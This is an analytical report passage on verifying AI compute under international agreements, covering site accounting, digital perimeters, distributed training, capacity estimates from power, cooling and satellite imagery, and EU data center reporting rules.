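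Once the equipment is in place, the verifier monitors the staff and the portals, which are the entrances, loading docks and other points that people and equipment must pass through. Inspectors monitored portals in a similar way under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile plant in Votkinsk and checked what left its gates, and Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. At a data center, inspectors would also have to check what came in, since an operator could cheat by adding chips.

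Inspectors would return at random times, and also whenever the operator wanted to change the hardware or the verifier demanded a challenge inspection to settle a suspicion. Because replacing a failed chip counts as a change, inspectors would in effect have to live at a large campus too. But one resident team could cover the whole campus and examine spare parts at the gate.

Harack and colleagues would add cameras, acoustic detectors, radar and accelerometers that could detect tampering but not what the chips were computing. They believe such sensors, if properly designed, would not reduce the operator's security at all. That seems optimistic, because they also list acoustic sensors and accelerometers among the channels that could leak secrets. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a partial solution in which the verifier's sensors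 would detect stray radio and sound signals but transmit nothing except an alarm. Under the draft's proposal, people or cameras would continuously monitor the outer perimeter, everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Inspectors would check a random sample of other components, such as seals and the sensors themselves.

*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates on-site inspections as established but invasive, and video inspections as relatively established and somewhat less invasive. In one version of a video inspection, an auditor watches live and tells the person holding the camera where to go. This could help an exporter check on a customer, but a government with time to prepare could control which rooms the auditor would be able to see.

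The individual methods are more developed than the full combination. Ansari describes a four-level scale for AI audits whose top level includes short-notice inspections, destructive testing of sample hardware and continuous monitoring for deception. The researchers who devised the scale judged its highest levels not yet feasible.

In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) thought inspections could probably detect unauthorized training only if the chips kept some kind of activity log. Harack and colleagues instead start with the data that enters and leaves the site.

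### The digital perimeter

A digital perimeter is a boundary that data can't cross without the verifier noticing. Harack and colleagues describe four forms. All four assume that inspectors have checked the hardware inside, that guards control access and that nobody can smuggle in another device.

An air gap removes every remote connection, so couriers carry encrypted files in and out, and the decryption keys travel separately. Cutting the cables is fairly easy, but radio waves and even sound can also carry data. Harack and colleagues are unsure how a verifier could reliably check an air-gapped site.

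With network verification, the connections stay in place and special hardware records all the traffic. The operator keeps the data, and the verifier receives cryptographic commitments, short codes that would no longer match if the operator later altered the data. Similar hardware can monitor each pod, so a cheater would have to defeat at least two devices.

A cryptographic boundary encrypts everything that leaves the site, using one key from the operator and another from the verifier. Either side could copy an encrypted file, but neither could read it without the other's consent, so a company could not train a forbidden model at the site and then secretly use it elsewhere.

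The fourth form combines network verification with the cryptographic boundary. The verifier has a record of all the traffic, and the encryption still protects any copy that gets out.

Harack and colleagues warn that a digital perimeter is not enough on its own. A verifier who can inspect all the data crossing the boundary still won't know its full meaning. For example, an operator might hide a message in the last digits of timestamps, where it would look like random noise. They also think the problem may be unresolvable for models that use outside tools such as the internet, because these models can send and receive data in so many ways. AI agents now use the internet routinely, so an agreement would have to restrict them at monitored sites or accept weaker checks there.

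RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) proposes a site with similar features that engineers could build with existing technology. The design divides the data center into strictly separate parts and uses data diodes, devices that let data travel in only one direction. RAND aims to stop foreign governments from stealing or manipulating a trained model, which is easier than proving to a rival what the site is doing. Even so, the design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. RAND recommends it for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and acknowledges that these constraints limit wider use.

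### Where each boundary lies

The case for site accounting depends on which boundary the verifier chooses.

| Unit | Physical boundary | Who controls it | Links that cross it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data hall | Interior walls and doors | The operator, or sometimes a tenant | Training network, storage links, power, coolant |
| Building | Outer walls and loading docks | The owner, operator or landlord | Links to neighboring buildings, power, often coolant |
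| Campus | Fence and gates | Usually one owner or operator | Grid connection, outside fiber, private links to other campuses |
| Cloud region | None around the whole region | The provider, with landlords at some sites | Internet connections, the provider's own network, customers' private lines |

A data hall is convenient for counting chips but often a poor place to measure their work. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) explains that each Fairwater site connects hundreds of thousands of GPUs on one flat network, with 800 gigabits per second for each GPU. If a hall held 6,000 of them, the connections between those chips and the rest of the site could carry up to:

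6,000 × 800 ÷ 8 = 600,000 gigabytes per second

Drawing the boundary around a single building has similar problems. Lockwood, who publishes technical notes on supercomputers, describes a Fairwater site with GPUs in one building, storage and ordinary processors in another, and cooling equipment in a third. If the verifier drew the boundary around the GPU building, even reading the training data would count as a transfer from outside.

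Meta's buildings are easier to separate. *ScaleAcross Explorer* (Li, Golden and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta trained Llama 3 on 16,000 GPUs in one building and Llama 4 on more than 100,000 GPUs across several buildings. The heaviest exchanges stayed within zones inside each building. Traffic between buildings was mainly gradients and model parameters, and made up only 11.3 percent of all traffic. Links between buildings had about an eighth to a third of the capacity needed for every GPU to communicate at full speed.

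A campus boundary encloses all these links if the buildings share a fence, but they may not. Li and colleagues describe networks that join buildings tens or hundreds of kilometers apart. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings with the same hardware owner or operator as one data center, usually if they are less than 10 kilometers apart, whether or not a network connects them. That is reasonable for a database, but inspectors would need a stricter rule, because two fenced sites 8 kilometers apart could count as one data center even though they have separate gates and trucks can travel between them on public roads.

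### When halls or sites should share an account

*Selection of material balance areas and item control areas* (1975), a US nuclear guide, requires measured transfers and calls for enough areas to locate a loss and identify how it happened. Applied to data centers, these rules favor different boundaries for counting chips and for counting computing.

Two halls on one flat network should share an account for computing use, because work passes between them constantly over thousands of links. Each hall could still be an inventory key measurement point, so that inspectors know where to look if chips are missing. If the halls have separate networks, they should have separate accounts, even if they are in the same building.

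The nuclear criterion on size, which ties the size of an area to the accuracy of its balance, limits how far this merging should go. Chips are countable items, so a large campus poses little difficulty for the hardware account. Chip-hours are harder, because a small percentage error at a very large site can conceal a lot of computing. Colossus 2, SpaceXAI's site in Memphis, has the equivalent of about 1.1 million H100s. A 1 percent error there would equal the work of 11,000 H100s. Under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, these could perform, in a year:

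11,000 × 1.98 × 10¹⁵ × 0.5 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 3.4 × 10²⁶ operations

That is about 340 times the draft's limit for a single training run. Splitting the account would make the discrepancy easier to find, but only if the network has a natural dividing point. Meta's network has less bandwidth between buildings than within them, so each building is a sensible area, but a flat network has no such dividing point.

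Sites that are far apart can also work as one system. Microsoft has connected its Fairwater campuses in Wisconsin and Atlanta with dedicated fiber. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the distance between them at roughly 700 miles. In Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, a company manager describes "a network of sites supporting that one job". Microsoft built the sites far apart because that is where land and power were available.

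A distance of 700 miles between data centers is not a serious technical obstacle to training a model across them. Light takes about 11 milliseconds to make the round trip through fiber. NVIDIA trained a model with 340 billion parameters across two data centers with a round-trip delay of 21 milliseconds and kept more than 96 percent of single-site efficiency. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* reports that the sites were 1,000 kilometers apart and that Google split the training of Gemini 2.5 among several nearby buildings.

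There is less evidence that companies train their largest models across distant campuses. Lockwood quotes a Microsoft technical report saying that the company trained its MAI-Base-1 model on 8,192 GPUs in one "logical cluster at one site". OpenAI has used the same network protocol to train several models at Fairwater and at its site in Abilene, Texas, but this does not show that any single run used both sites.

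Even if a company divided a run between Wisconsin and Atlanta, the campuses should keep separate hardware accounts. Each has its own gates, and under a merged account nobody would have to report chips trucked from one to the other. Merging the accounts for every shared run would also be impractical. Microsoft says its network can reallocate work among sites dynamically, whereas changing a nuclear facility's material balance areas requires agreement between the state and the IAEA.

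A training run split between campuses needs a single record. Suppose an agreement limits runs to 10²⁶ operations, and a company performs half of a 1.6 × 10²⁶ run at each of two campuses. Each site's account would show 0.8 × 10²⁶, which is within the limit. Both sites should report the work under the same run number so that the verifier can add the figures. The verifier could also compare each site's records of traffic on the private link between them, much as the IAEA compares reports from the sender and receiver of nuclear material.

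Merging distant sites makes more sense when they are small. An agreement aimed at very large runs could put 20 university clusters with 50 chips each into one account, much as the IAEA uses catch-all areas for minor users of nuclear material. The agreement would still need to list the chips at each university. It could not treat the clusters as minor if its limits were as low as those in MIRI's draft.

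### Why a cloud region suits a summary report

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, describes a region as "a physical location around the world where we cluster data centers". According to AWS's *Regions and Availability Zones*, each region has at least three availability zones, and each zone consists of one or more data centers. The zones in a region are many kilometers apart but within 100 kilometers of one another. AWS has 39 regions and 123 zones.

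An inspector can't monitor such a region by watching a single gate or metering a shared electricity supply, because each zone has its own power, cooling and physical security. AWS's *Availability Zones* explains that the company separates the zones so that a power failure, water disruption or cut fiber should not affect all of them at once.

The definition also varies among providers. Google Cloud calls its regions and zones "logical abstractions of underlying physical resources". Its regions normally have three or more zones in at least three data centers, but in Stockholm, Mexico, Osaka and Montreal, three zones occupy one or two data centers. Google leases some of its data centers from other companies. A verifier who counted zones would therefore not learn how many buildings to inspect or who controls access to them.

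Regional totals can still be useful in summary reports. A state could publish the number of AI chips in each region and give inspectors the addresses and site accounts confidentially. If a provider reported 60,000 chips in a region and its site accounts added up to 52,000, inspectors would know that 8,000 were missing from the accounts, but they would have to visit the sites to find them.

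## The case against accounting by facility

Even if site accounts covered every chip in a region, a verifier would know where the chips were but not how they had been used. Some researchers doubt that site accounts could ever provide that information, or that nuclear safeguards are the right model.

### Why inspectors can't recount a chip-hour

Nuclear accounting works partly because uranium persists. If inspectors find 480 kilograms at a plant whose books show 500, they can have the operator clean out the equipment and weigh everything again. Baker and colleagues note that the IAEA commonly responds to ambiguous findings by re-establishing a plant's inventory, although this is slow and expensive. A plant's work also leaves material behind. If an operator enriches more uranium than it declares, the extra product and depleted waste have to be somewhere.

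Chip-hours leave no stock that inspectors can measure later. Suppose a verifier doubts the records of 10,000 chips for one week in March, a total of 1.68 million chip-hours. Inspectors who arrive in April may find all 10,000 chips in place, but the electricity used that week will have dissipated as heat. If the chips produced a forbidden model with a trillion parameters, someone could have carried the model, about 2 terabytes, out of the building on one drive.

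Chip-hours also don't balance the way kilograms of nuclear material do. The closest equivalent to a material balance is to compare the hours the chips could have run with the hours the operator reports. A gap might mean hidden training, but it might also mean repairs or idle chips.

Operators could keep records in place of material by storing the training data, code and intermediate results. The verifier would then rerun a random sample of the work on computers that both sides trust. The sample could be small, as it can when inspectors look for missing chips. Storage would cost little. At the prices Baker and colleagues use, keeping a terabyte of text for a month costs about $4, while processing it with a model of 70 billion parameters costs about $20,000.

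A rerun may not reproduce the original result exactly, because chips can add the same numbers in a different order and round them differently. Baker and colleagues identify six such obstacles to reproducing inference results and think that fairly simple methods, such as calculating with whole numbers, can remove all six.

The harder problem is that rerunning a workload tests only the records an operator hands over. To detect a run the operator left out, the verifier needs independent measurements taken during it. Inspectors can recount the drums in a uranium store after a camera fails, but if monitoring fails at a data center, they may never learn what happened during the gap. This is a good reason not to account for chip-hours like kilograms of uranium, but it does not apply to site accounts of the chips themselves, which inspectors can recount.

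### Training spread over many sites

A developer who splits a training run among enough small sites could keep each site below the declaration threshold. Ansari compares this to "structuring", in which money launderers divide a payment to avoid reporting rules, and says the strongest sceptical position in the literature is based on distributed training. If distributed training continues to scale, the largest training runs could become physically hard to detect within a decade.

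How serious this is depends on who supplies the chips. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) calls a run "distributed" if one organization coordinates several distant sites, as OpenAI did for GPT-4.5, and "decentralized" if many parties contribute chips without a central coordinator.

Distributed training at the largest scale would still need large sites. Epoch AI worked out how a company could use 10 gigawatts for one run by linking 23 US sites with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. The run would take at most 5 percent longer than at a single campus, and the network would add less than 1 percent to construction costs. But each site would have 300 to 800 megawatts, so inspectors would have 23 large sites to find and monitor instead of one. Epoch AI expects companies to prefer single campuses where they can get the power.

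Newer methods make the sites less dependent on one another. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) describes a system in which each group of chips trains its own copy of a model and sends parts of it to a central synchronizer, which merges what arrives in time without waiting for the rest. Google DeepMind (2026) used the system to train a model with 12 billion parameters across four US regions. The links carried only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly what existing connections between data centers can provide.

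Models trained this way did as well on benchmarks as conventionally trained ones. The developers tested the method on thousands of chips and simulated larger runs. In one simulation, 2.4 million chips each failed about once a year. Dividing them into 16 groups kept 86 percent of their time productive, compared with 40 percent for a single group that could continue without its failed parts. Such a run could also continue if inspectors shut down one of its sites.

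Decentralized runs are much smaller, but some of their sites are almost impossible to distinguish from ordinary offices and homes.

| Model | Parameters | Where the chips were | Training operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | Up to 14 locations with eight H100s each | 6 × 10²² |
| Covenant-72B (2026) | 72 billion | Participants with at least eight B200s each | About 4.8 × 10²³ |
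| Pluralis-8B (2026) | 8.6 billion | 330 participants, mostly with consumer GPUs | About 2.6 × 10²² |

The last two totals use the standard estimate of six operations per parameter for each token of training data. All three runs exceeded the 10²² operations at which MIRI's draft treaty would require supervision, and Covenant-72B used nearly half the 10²⁴ at which it would ban training. *Agora* (2026), which describes the Pluralis-8B run, reports that each participant only ever held part of the model.

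*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) compares the model of that name with LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta trained conventionally in 2023 on nearly twice as much data. Covenant-72B scored slightly higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge (67.1 percent to 65.6), but lower on HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning (80.6 percent to 84.3). It therefore roughly matched a centralized model more than two years older.

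Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) found that the largest decentralized training runs completed by then had used about a thousandth as much computing as the largest conventional ones. Decentralized runs were growing about 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, they would catch up in about five and a half years, but Epoch AI considers this unlikely because volunteers would struggle to gather enough chips.

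That reasoning is less reassuring to an arms control verifier, because a government that wanted to cheat could buy 100,000 chips and distribute them itself instead of relying on volunteers.

Splitting a training run across many sites would make it less efficient. With DiLoCo, going from one group of chips to eight had about the same effect on the model as losing a third of the computing. Epoch AI extrapolates that a run with 10,000 groups would need about six times as much computing as a centralized one, although nobody has tested this. Real costs are also uncertain because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), decentralized projects do not typically report them. Needing six times as much computing would deter most companies, but perhaps not a government that expected a military advantage.

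Harack and colleagues concluded that states could verify data center rules after about five years of serious effort. They reached this conclusion even while assuming that developers could spread training over many data centers with almost no loss of efficiency, that algorithms would improve rapidly, that militaries and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to cover even that work.

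The drawback is that verification would have to cover small data centers as well as large ones. If a state split 100,000 chips into groups of eight at separate sites, there would be 12,500 sites to monitor. No inspectorate could station people at all of them, so equipment attached to the chips would have to do most of the monitoring. Verifying data centers would also miss computers elsewhere, including many of those that trained Pluralis-8B.

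### What Baker and colleagues rely on instead

Baker and colleagues judge a verification system by its weakest part, because a sensible cheater would target it. Design information verification would help with one of the verifier's tasks they describe, the search for hidden chips, by revealing secret rooms in known data centers. It would reveal very little about what the declared chips were computing, and nothing about a data center the state had not declared.

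They therefore include design verification in a list of 15 supplementary measures, which either can't complete any of the tasks or are ones a state could clearly get around even if inspectors applied them well. Satellite images and searches for undeclared clusters are on the same list. A state might build a data center underwater or disguise it as something else, and dividing the chips among many sites would make the search harder.

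Baker and colleagues prefer to account for computing rather than electricity, because electricity has too many other uses. But they define a large cluster by who controls it, not by where it is. Under their definition, a company with 5,000 chips spread evenly across 50 buildings would have one large cluster to declare, whereas a site system with a threshold of 500 chips per building would not require it to declare anything.

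They would rely on six largely independent methods:

- security features inside the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, the chips' power use
- protected channels for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each of the six verification methods could in principle complete all the verifier's tasks. The three technical methods will probably remain possible to circumvent until researchers make substantial progress. The other three need less preparation, and they can still work when chips are spread over more sites, because the work still involves many people. Meta listed 529 contributors to Llama 3, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. Whether any such contributors would report a violation depends on their loyalties and on how many of them need to know about it. Automation could reduce the number of possible whistleblowers.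 Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI engineering systems to be trained to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but a government might remove that training.

The low ranking of design verification is fair, but it understates how much the technical methods depend on access to buildings. One of them uses secure boot, which lets a chip run only approved system software. Unless the chips are tamper-proof, inspectors have to examine a random sample of them to check that nobody has disabled secure boot. A network tap is useful only if no second cable bypasses it, and inspectors looking for such a cable need to know where the walls, ducts and network rooms are.

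Design verification alone does not meet any of the IAEA's objectives, as Fordow showed. It is useful because it makes other evidence from a declared site more reliable.

### Chemical weapons and nuclear tests as models

Other critics object to the IAEA as a template. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from the Alva Myrdal Centre at Uppsala University, calls for a new organization rather than extending the IAEA's duties to AI. The new organization would be modeled on the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which works closely with industry, and the organization that monitors for nuclear test explosions (CTBTO), which has 337 monitoring facilities worldwide.

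Andersson Sundén and colleagues draw their evidence from a database of 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties from 1959 to 2015. In bilateral treaties, states inspected each other 95 percent of the time and used inspectors from an institution 4.9 percent of the time. Multilateral treaties used institutional inspectors 47.4 percent of the time. Institutional inspectors were also eight to nine times as likely to use remote monitoring. All ten clauses that protected satellites and other national means of surveillance from interference were in bilateral treaties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues would like a multilateral AI treaty to protect these means of surveillance too.

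Under one proposal, a monitoring network would continuously collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, along with information that companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit the most important sites routinely, and others when the data looked unusual or a state requested a visit. Some anomalies would trigger a challenge inspection automatically, because states have historically been reluctant to accuse a violator with a powerful ally.

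The automatic trigger is a useful idea, but the data do not favor the OPCW or the CTBTO over the IAEA. The IAEA is an institutional inspectorate too, and Andersson Sundén and colleagues cite its cameras and seals as examples of remote monitoring. The figures also count how often states chose an arrangement, not how well it worked. Some of the difficulties that Andersson Sundén and colleagues identify would affect any inspectorate. For example, IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

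Copying these organizations would not remove the need for site declarations either. The Chemical Weapons Convention requires states to declare plant sites that exceed set production levels, such as 30 tonnes a year of phosgene, an industrial chemical once used as a poison gas. The test-ban network needs no list of sites because seismometers in other countries can detect an underground explosion, but a training run sends out no such signal. If grid data showed a data center drawing 200 megawatts, monitors would need a declared figure, say 120 megawatts, to judge whether this was unusual.

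### Evaluating a state as a whole

The IAEA does not rely on facility accounts alone. Roughly once a year, it evaluates each state's nuclear program using the state's reports, inspectors' findings, and outside information such as news, scientific papers and tips from other governments (Krawec 2026, *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*). Analysts compare these sources and look for contradictions.

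In AI, this could partly make up for what site accounts miss. Suppose a state declares 12 data centers and all their accounts balance, but shipping records show that it bought enough network switches for 15. The extra switches might be spares, and no site account would be wrong, but the verifier would have a reason to ask where they were.

Krawec takes no position on whether there should be an IAEA for AI, but looks for AI equivalents of 24 of the agency's tools. She discusses three in detail, and the most feasible is a public database modeled on the IAEA's Open Source Information System. That system automatically searches for relevant material and adds new entries twice a day, which analysts then check. Independent researchers could build an AI version without permission from any government or company. Krawec rates voluntary reporting by AI companies as moderately feasible.

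A full inventory of the hardware in each data center is the closest tool to a material balance area's stock list, but it gets a low rating for now because no central body has the power to demand it. A public database could therefore come years before the first site account. Analysts could use the database to find data centers, but they could not use it to detect false declarations until states began making declarations.

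## Whether declared power, cooling and network capacity can be verified

Analysts can't show that a declaration is false unless it contains figures they can check. For a data center, the most useful figures are probably the capacities of its power supply, cooling and network, because these limit how many chips it can run. Much of the power and cooling equipment is outdoors, and companies often describe it in permit applications. Most of the network is inside the building, where only an inspector would see it.

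### What a design declaration would ask

No agreement between states includes a design questionnaire for AI data centers. A short one modeled on the IAEA's reactor form might have seven items.

| Declared item | What an inspector could confirm | What a satellite image could show | What permits or outside records could show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid connection | Supply lines, main meter, contract limit | Power lines and substation | The utility's record of the contracted load |
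| Transformers | Rating of each unit, spares | Number and rough size | Sometimes ratings, in building or utility plans |
| On-site generation | Rating of each generator or turbine | Rows of generators, exhaust stacks | Number and rating, in air quality permits |
| Heat rejection | Capacity of chillers, pumps and pipes | Type and number of units, number of fans | Sometimes water flow or cooling capacity |
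| Floor plan and rack positions | Rooms, racks and the power feed to each rack | Roof area | Building plans, possibly out of date |
| Interconnect layout | Switches, ports and cable routes | Nothing | Usually nothing |
| Uplink capacity | Fiber entry points and the equipment on each fiber | Trenches during construction | Permits for cable routes, carriers' records |

Equipment ratings usually exceed the load. A 100-megawatt site might have four transformers that can each carry 40 megawatts, or 160 megawatts in total, so that it can keep running if one fails. The operator would therefore have to declare which equipment is spare, and inspectors would have to judge whether the declaration is believable.

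Estimates based on backup generators can err in the other direction, making a site seem smaller than it is. Operators need air quality permits for backup diesel engines, and they often install enough to carry a site's full peak load. But Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that backup capacity is sometimes much lower than the peak, increasingly so at the largest AI sites.

Uplink capacity is the easiest item to understate. One cable can contain hundreds of optical fibers, and the capacity of each depends on the equipment at its ends, which a technician can replace in an afternoon. Suppose an operator declares four fiber pairs carrying 10 terabits per second each, in a cable with 144 pairs. Using the other 140 pairs at the same rate would raise the capacity from 40 to 1,440 terabits per second without laying new cable.

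Inspectors could seal the unused fibers where they enter the building. But even an accurate figure for uplink capacity would reveal little about training. Google DeepMind's training run for a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions needed links of only 2 to 5 gigabits per second, roughly a ten-thousandth of the 40 terabits per second in the example. Larger models would need more, but that capacity leaves a wide margin.

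Operators would probably object most to handing over floor plans and network diagrams. Under INFCIRC/153, a state can keep especially sensitive design information on its own premises, as long as inspectors can examine it there. An AI agreement could allow the same and let inspectors take away only totals, such as the number of racks and switches.

The declaration should also come early. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years. A rule like the IAEA's modified Code 3.1, which requires states to declare a nuclear plant once they decide to build it, would let inspectors see cables and ducts before builders cover them.

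### From megawatts to chips

Suppose a site can draw 100 megawatts at the meter, and its total power is 1.25 times its IT load. The IT load is then:

100 ÷ 1.25 = 80 MW

If each chip needs 2 kilowatts, including its share of the power for servers, storage and network equipment, the site can run at most:

80,000 ÷ 2 = 40,000 chips

Two kilowatts per chip is a reasonable figure for recent hardware. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's own power rating by 1.74 to allow for the rest of the computing equipment, a factor it derived from Nvidia's 72-chip rack. Nvidia rates the B200 chips in that rack at up to 1.2 kilowatts, so each would need about 2.1 kilowatts including its share of that equipment.

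A 10 percent error in the IT load could hide 4,000 chips. If they were B200s, they would equal about 9,000 H100s and, under the assumptions of MIRI's draft treaty, could reach its banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 31 hours. The calculation is therefore far too imprecise to enforce a limit that low. One such error could be acceptable under an agreement on runs that need 100,000 chips, but the same error at 25 sites could hide 100,000 chips in total.

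Errors in the two ratios also multiply. An operator who wanted to hide chips could overstate both the power lost to cooling and the power each chip needs.

| Total power ÷ IT load | Kilowatts per chip | Most chips the site can run |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 (declared) | 2.0 (declared) | 40,000 |
| 1.15 | 2.0 | 43,500 |
| 1.25 | 1.8 | 44,400 |
| 1.15 | 1.8 | 48,300 |

If the figures in the last row were the true ones, the site could run 8,300 more chips than the declaration implied. Inspectors could reduce the uncertainty by checking the server models and by measuring power on both sides of the cooling plant with the meters described in the next section.

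Inspectors could also count racks and switches inside the halls. If each rack holds 72 chips and draws 120 kilowatts, 40,000 chips would fill about 556 racks and use 67 of the 80 megawatts. The other 13 megawatts would supply storage, ordinary servers and the network. If inspectors found 620 racks, the operator would have to explain the extra 64, which could hold about 4,600 chips.

The network gives a similar check. Assume that each chip has one network port and that the switches nearest the chips have 64 ports, half for chips and half for links to other switches. The site would need:

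40,000 ÷ 32 = 1,250 switches

With 1,400 of these switches, it would have ports for another 4,800 chips. Some of the surplus might be spares, but spare switches are usually boxed or unplugged, and inspectors can trace the cables from the rest.

All of these calculations work better for ruling out hidden chips than for confirming a declared number. A site with an IT load of 2 megawatts can't be running 40,000 modern chips. But a site with 80 megawatts might hold only 20,000 if the operator built it with room to grow, or 50,000 if the operator limited power to 1.6 kilowatts per chip. Such limits usually reduce performance by a smaller percentage than power. Power capacity restricts how many chips can run at once, but an operator can install more and leave some switched off.

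### Heat as a second estimate

The electricity a site's IT equipment uses ends up as heat, so the cooling equipment gives a second estimate of the IT load. This estimate includes power from on-site gas turbines, which an estimate based on the grid connection leaves out. An operator would also have to disguise two sets of equipment to make both estimates wrong in the same direction.

Epoch AI uses this formula:

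IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead allows for heat from power supplies, lighting and other equipment that isn't doing any computing. Suppose the site in the example has 60 chillers that can each remove 1.6 megawatts of heat, six of them are spares, and the overhead is 1.08:

1.6 × 54 ÷ 1.08 = 80 MW

An analyst who didn't know about the spares would calculate 89 megawatts, enough for 4,400 more chips. Engineers also choose chillers for the hottest days of the year, when each one removes less heat than its catalog rating. Estimates of computing based on cooling capacity therefore tend to be too high, as do those based on transformer ratings.

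Some sites use cooling towers, which remove heat mainly by evaporating water. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes roughly 2.4 megajoules, so a site that removed 86 megawatts entirely by evaporation would use about 3,100 cubic meters a day. Water bills could provide a third estimate at such a site. They would be useless at a site with dry coolers or a closed loop, which may use very little water even at full power.

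Heat is hard to hide from a thermal camera on a drone, but an operator could make it less obvious by discharging it into a river or using it to heat homes in a city. Inspectors could check either arrangement by measuring the flow and temperature in the pipes. An analyst with only a photograph of the roof might miss the cooling entirely.

### How well outsiders can estimate capacity

Epoch AI's researchers once searched satellite images of Madison County, Mississippi, for new Amazon sites. They found a large area of freshly cleared land and compared the buildings on it with a known Amazon data center in Indiana. The combination of outdoor cooling units, rows of backup generators and a substation usually distinguishes an AI data center from a warehouse or factory.

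Once they have found a site, the researchers identify the type of cooling unit, then count and measure the units and their fans. A statistical model based on the specifications of hundreds of commercial products converts these observations into cooling capacity. To show individual fans, each pixel in the images must cover 30 centimeters or less.

One building at Google's site in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters wide. The model put their capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. By industry convention, every 3 gallons per minute corresponds to about 4.4 kilowatts of cooling:

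144,480 ÷ 3 × 4.396 ≈ 212,000 kW, or 212 MW

Epoch AI has been able to compare its cooling capacity estimates with the true capacity at only two sites, and they were nearly perfect at both. The estimates matched other reference figures, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips, less closely, ranging from 77 to 118 percent of those figures. Epoch AI had also adjusted its model using the same reference data, so the model might do worse on new sites.

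Its broader analysis suggests that 80 percent of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For an estimate of 80 megawatts, the true value would probably be between 57 and 112 megawatts. At 2 kilowatts per chip, the site could run between about 29,000 and 56,000 chips. An outsider could not detect a 10 percent error in the declaration.

A much larger discrepancy, such as an estimate of 80 megawatts for a site declared at 40, would stand out. If the errors in the estimates follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the estimate would be at least twice the true value at only about one in 240 accurately declared sites. The verifier would have good grounds to ask for a visit, but not to accuse the state of cheating.

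Analysts can also make larger mistakes by misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it used its model for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size. The equipment turned out to be air-cooled condensers.

Using several sources together is better than relying on one. For the OpenAI and Oracle site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI had six sources on total power, including direct reports and its own models of cooling and chips. The figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts per building, and Epoch AI settled on 147.

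The Federation of American Scientists notes that Epoch AI has published its general method but does not explain in detail how to interpret the images. A treaty organization would have to provide that detail, because an accused government would want to repeat the analysis, and its experts might reasonably disagree about whether a blurred rectangle was a chiller.

Coverage is a bigger problem than accuracy. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. Many sites below 100 megawatts are missing, and together they could contain much of the remaining capacity. Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious cooling fans outside but can hold tens of thousands of its Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this kind of building to become less practical as racks use more power.

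The companies in the database have also had little reason to deceive anyone about their chillers. Some of the best evidence comes from American permit records, which local governments often publish online. A state that wanted to cheat could stop publishing permits or put its cooling equipment under a roof. Satellite estimates would still help verifiers find large sites and notice large errors in declarations, but an agreement could not rely on them to confirm a declared figure.

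### What operators already have to report

The European Union already has a rule that resembles a design declaration, although its purpose is to save energy. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 requires operators to report on every data center with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kilowatts. The first reports were due in September 2024, and later ones are due each May.

The form asks for much of what a verifier would want. EY and Borderstep's *First Technical Report* (2025), a study for the Commission, lists installed IT power, total floor area and computer room area, the energy used by the whole site and by its IT equipment, and water supply. Operators also report how much spare electrical and cooling equipment they have, the capacity of their servers, and their incoming and outgoing bandwidth. But the list does not include the number of AI chips.

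Only 35 percent of the EU's data centers reported in the first round, or 770 out of an estimated 2,199. The proportion varied widely.

| Country | Estimated data centers | Reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 456 | 335 | 73% |
| France | 264 | 133 | 50% |
| Netherlands | 192 | 85 | 44% |
| Ireland | 123 | 18 | 15% |
| Sweden | 103 | 7 | 7% |

Six countries had no usable data. These shares are approximate, partly because the estimated totals rely heavily on a directory that data centers join voluntarily. Germany's share may also be too high, because its national law requires reports from some sites below the EU threshold and the study included those sites.

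Simple arithmetic shows problems in the reports. The average data center reported 17.1 megawatts of installed IT power, but the average annual energy use of IT equipment was equivalent to only 1.8 megawatts running continuously, which would mean sites used about a tenth of their capacity. The medians, 1.29 megawatts installed and 0.61 in use, are much more plausible. EY and Borderstep suspected outliers or mistaken units in some other figures, and these averages may have the same problems. Operators could also omit energy figures in the first round, so the two averages may cover different sites.

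According to EUDCA, the European data center industry's association, operators have to report computing equipment only if they installed it after June 6, 2024. An operator could therefore report no computing capacity for a hall filled with AI chips before then. The directive also exempts sites used only for defense or civil protection from its duty to publish information, and these might be the sites a rival government most wanted to know about.

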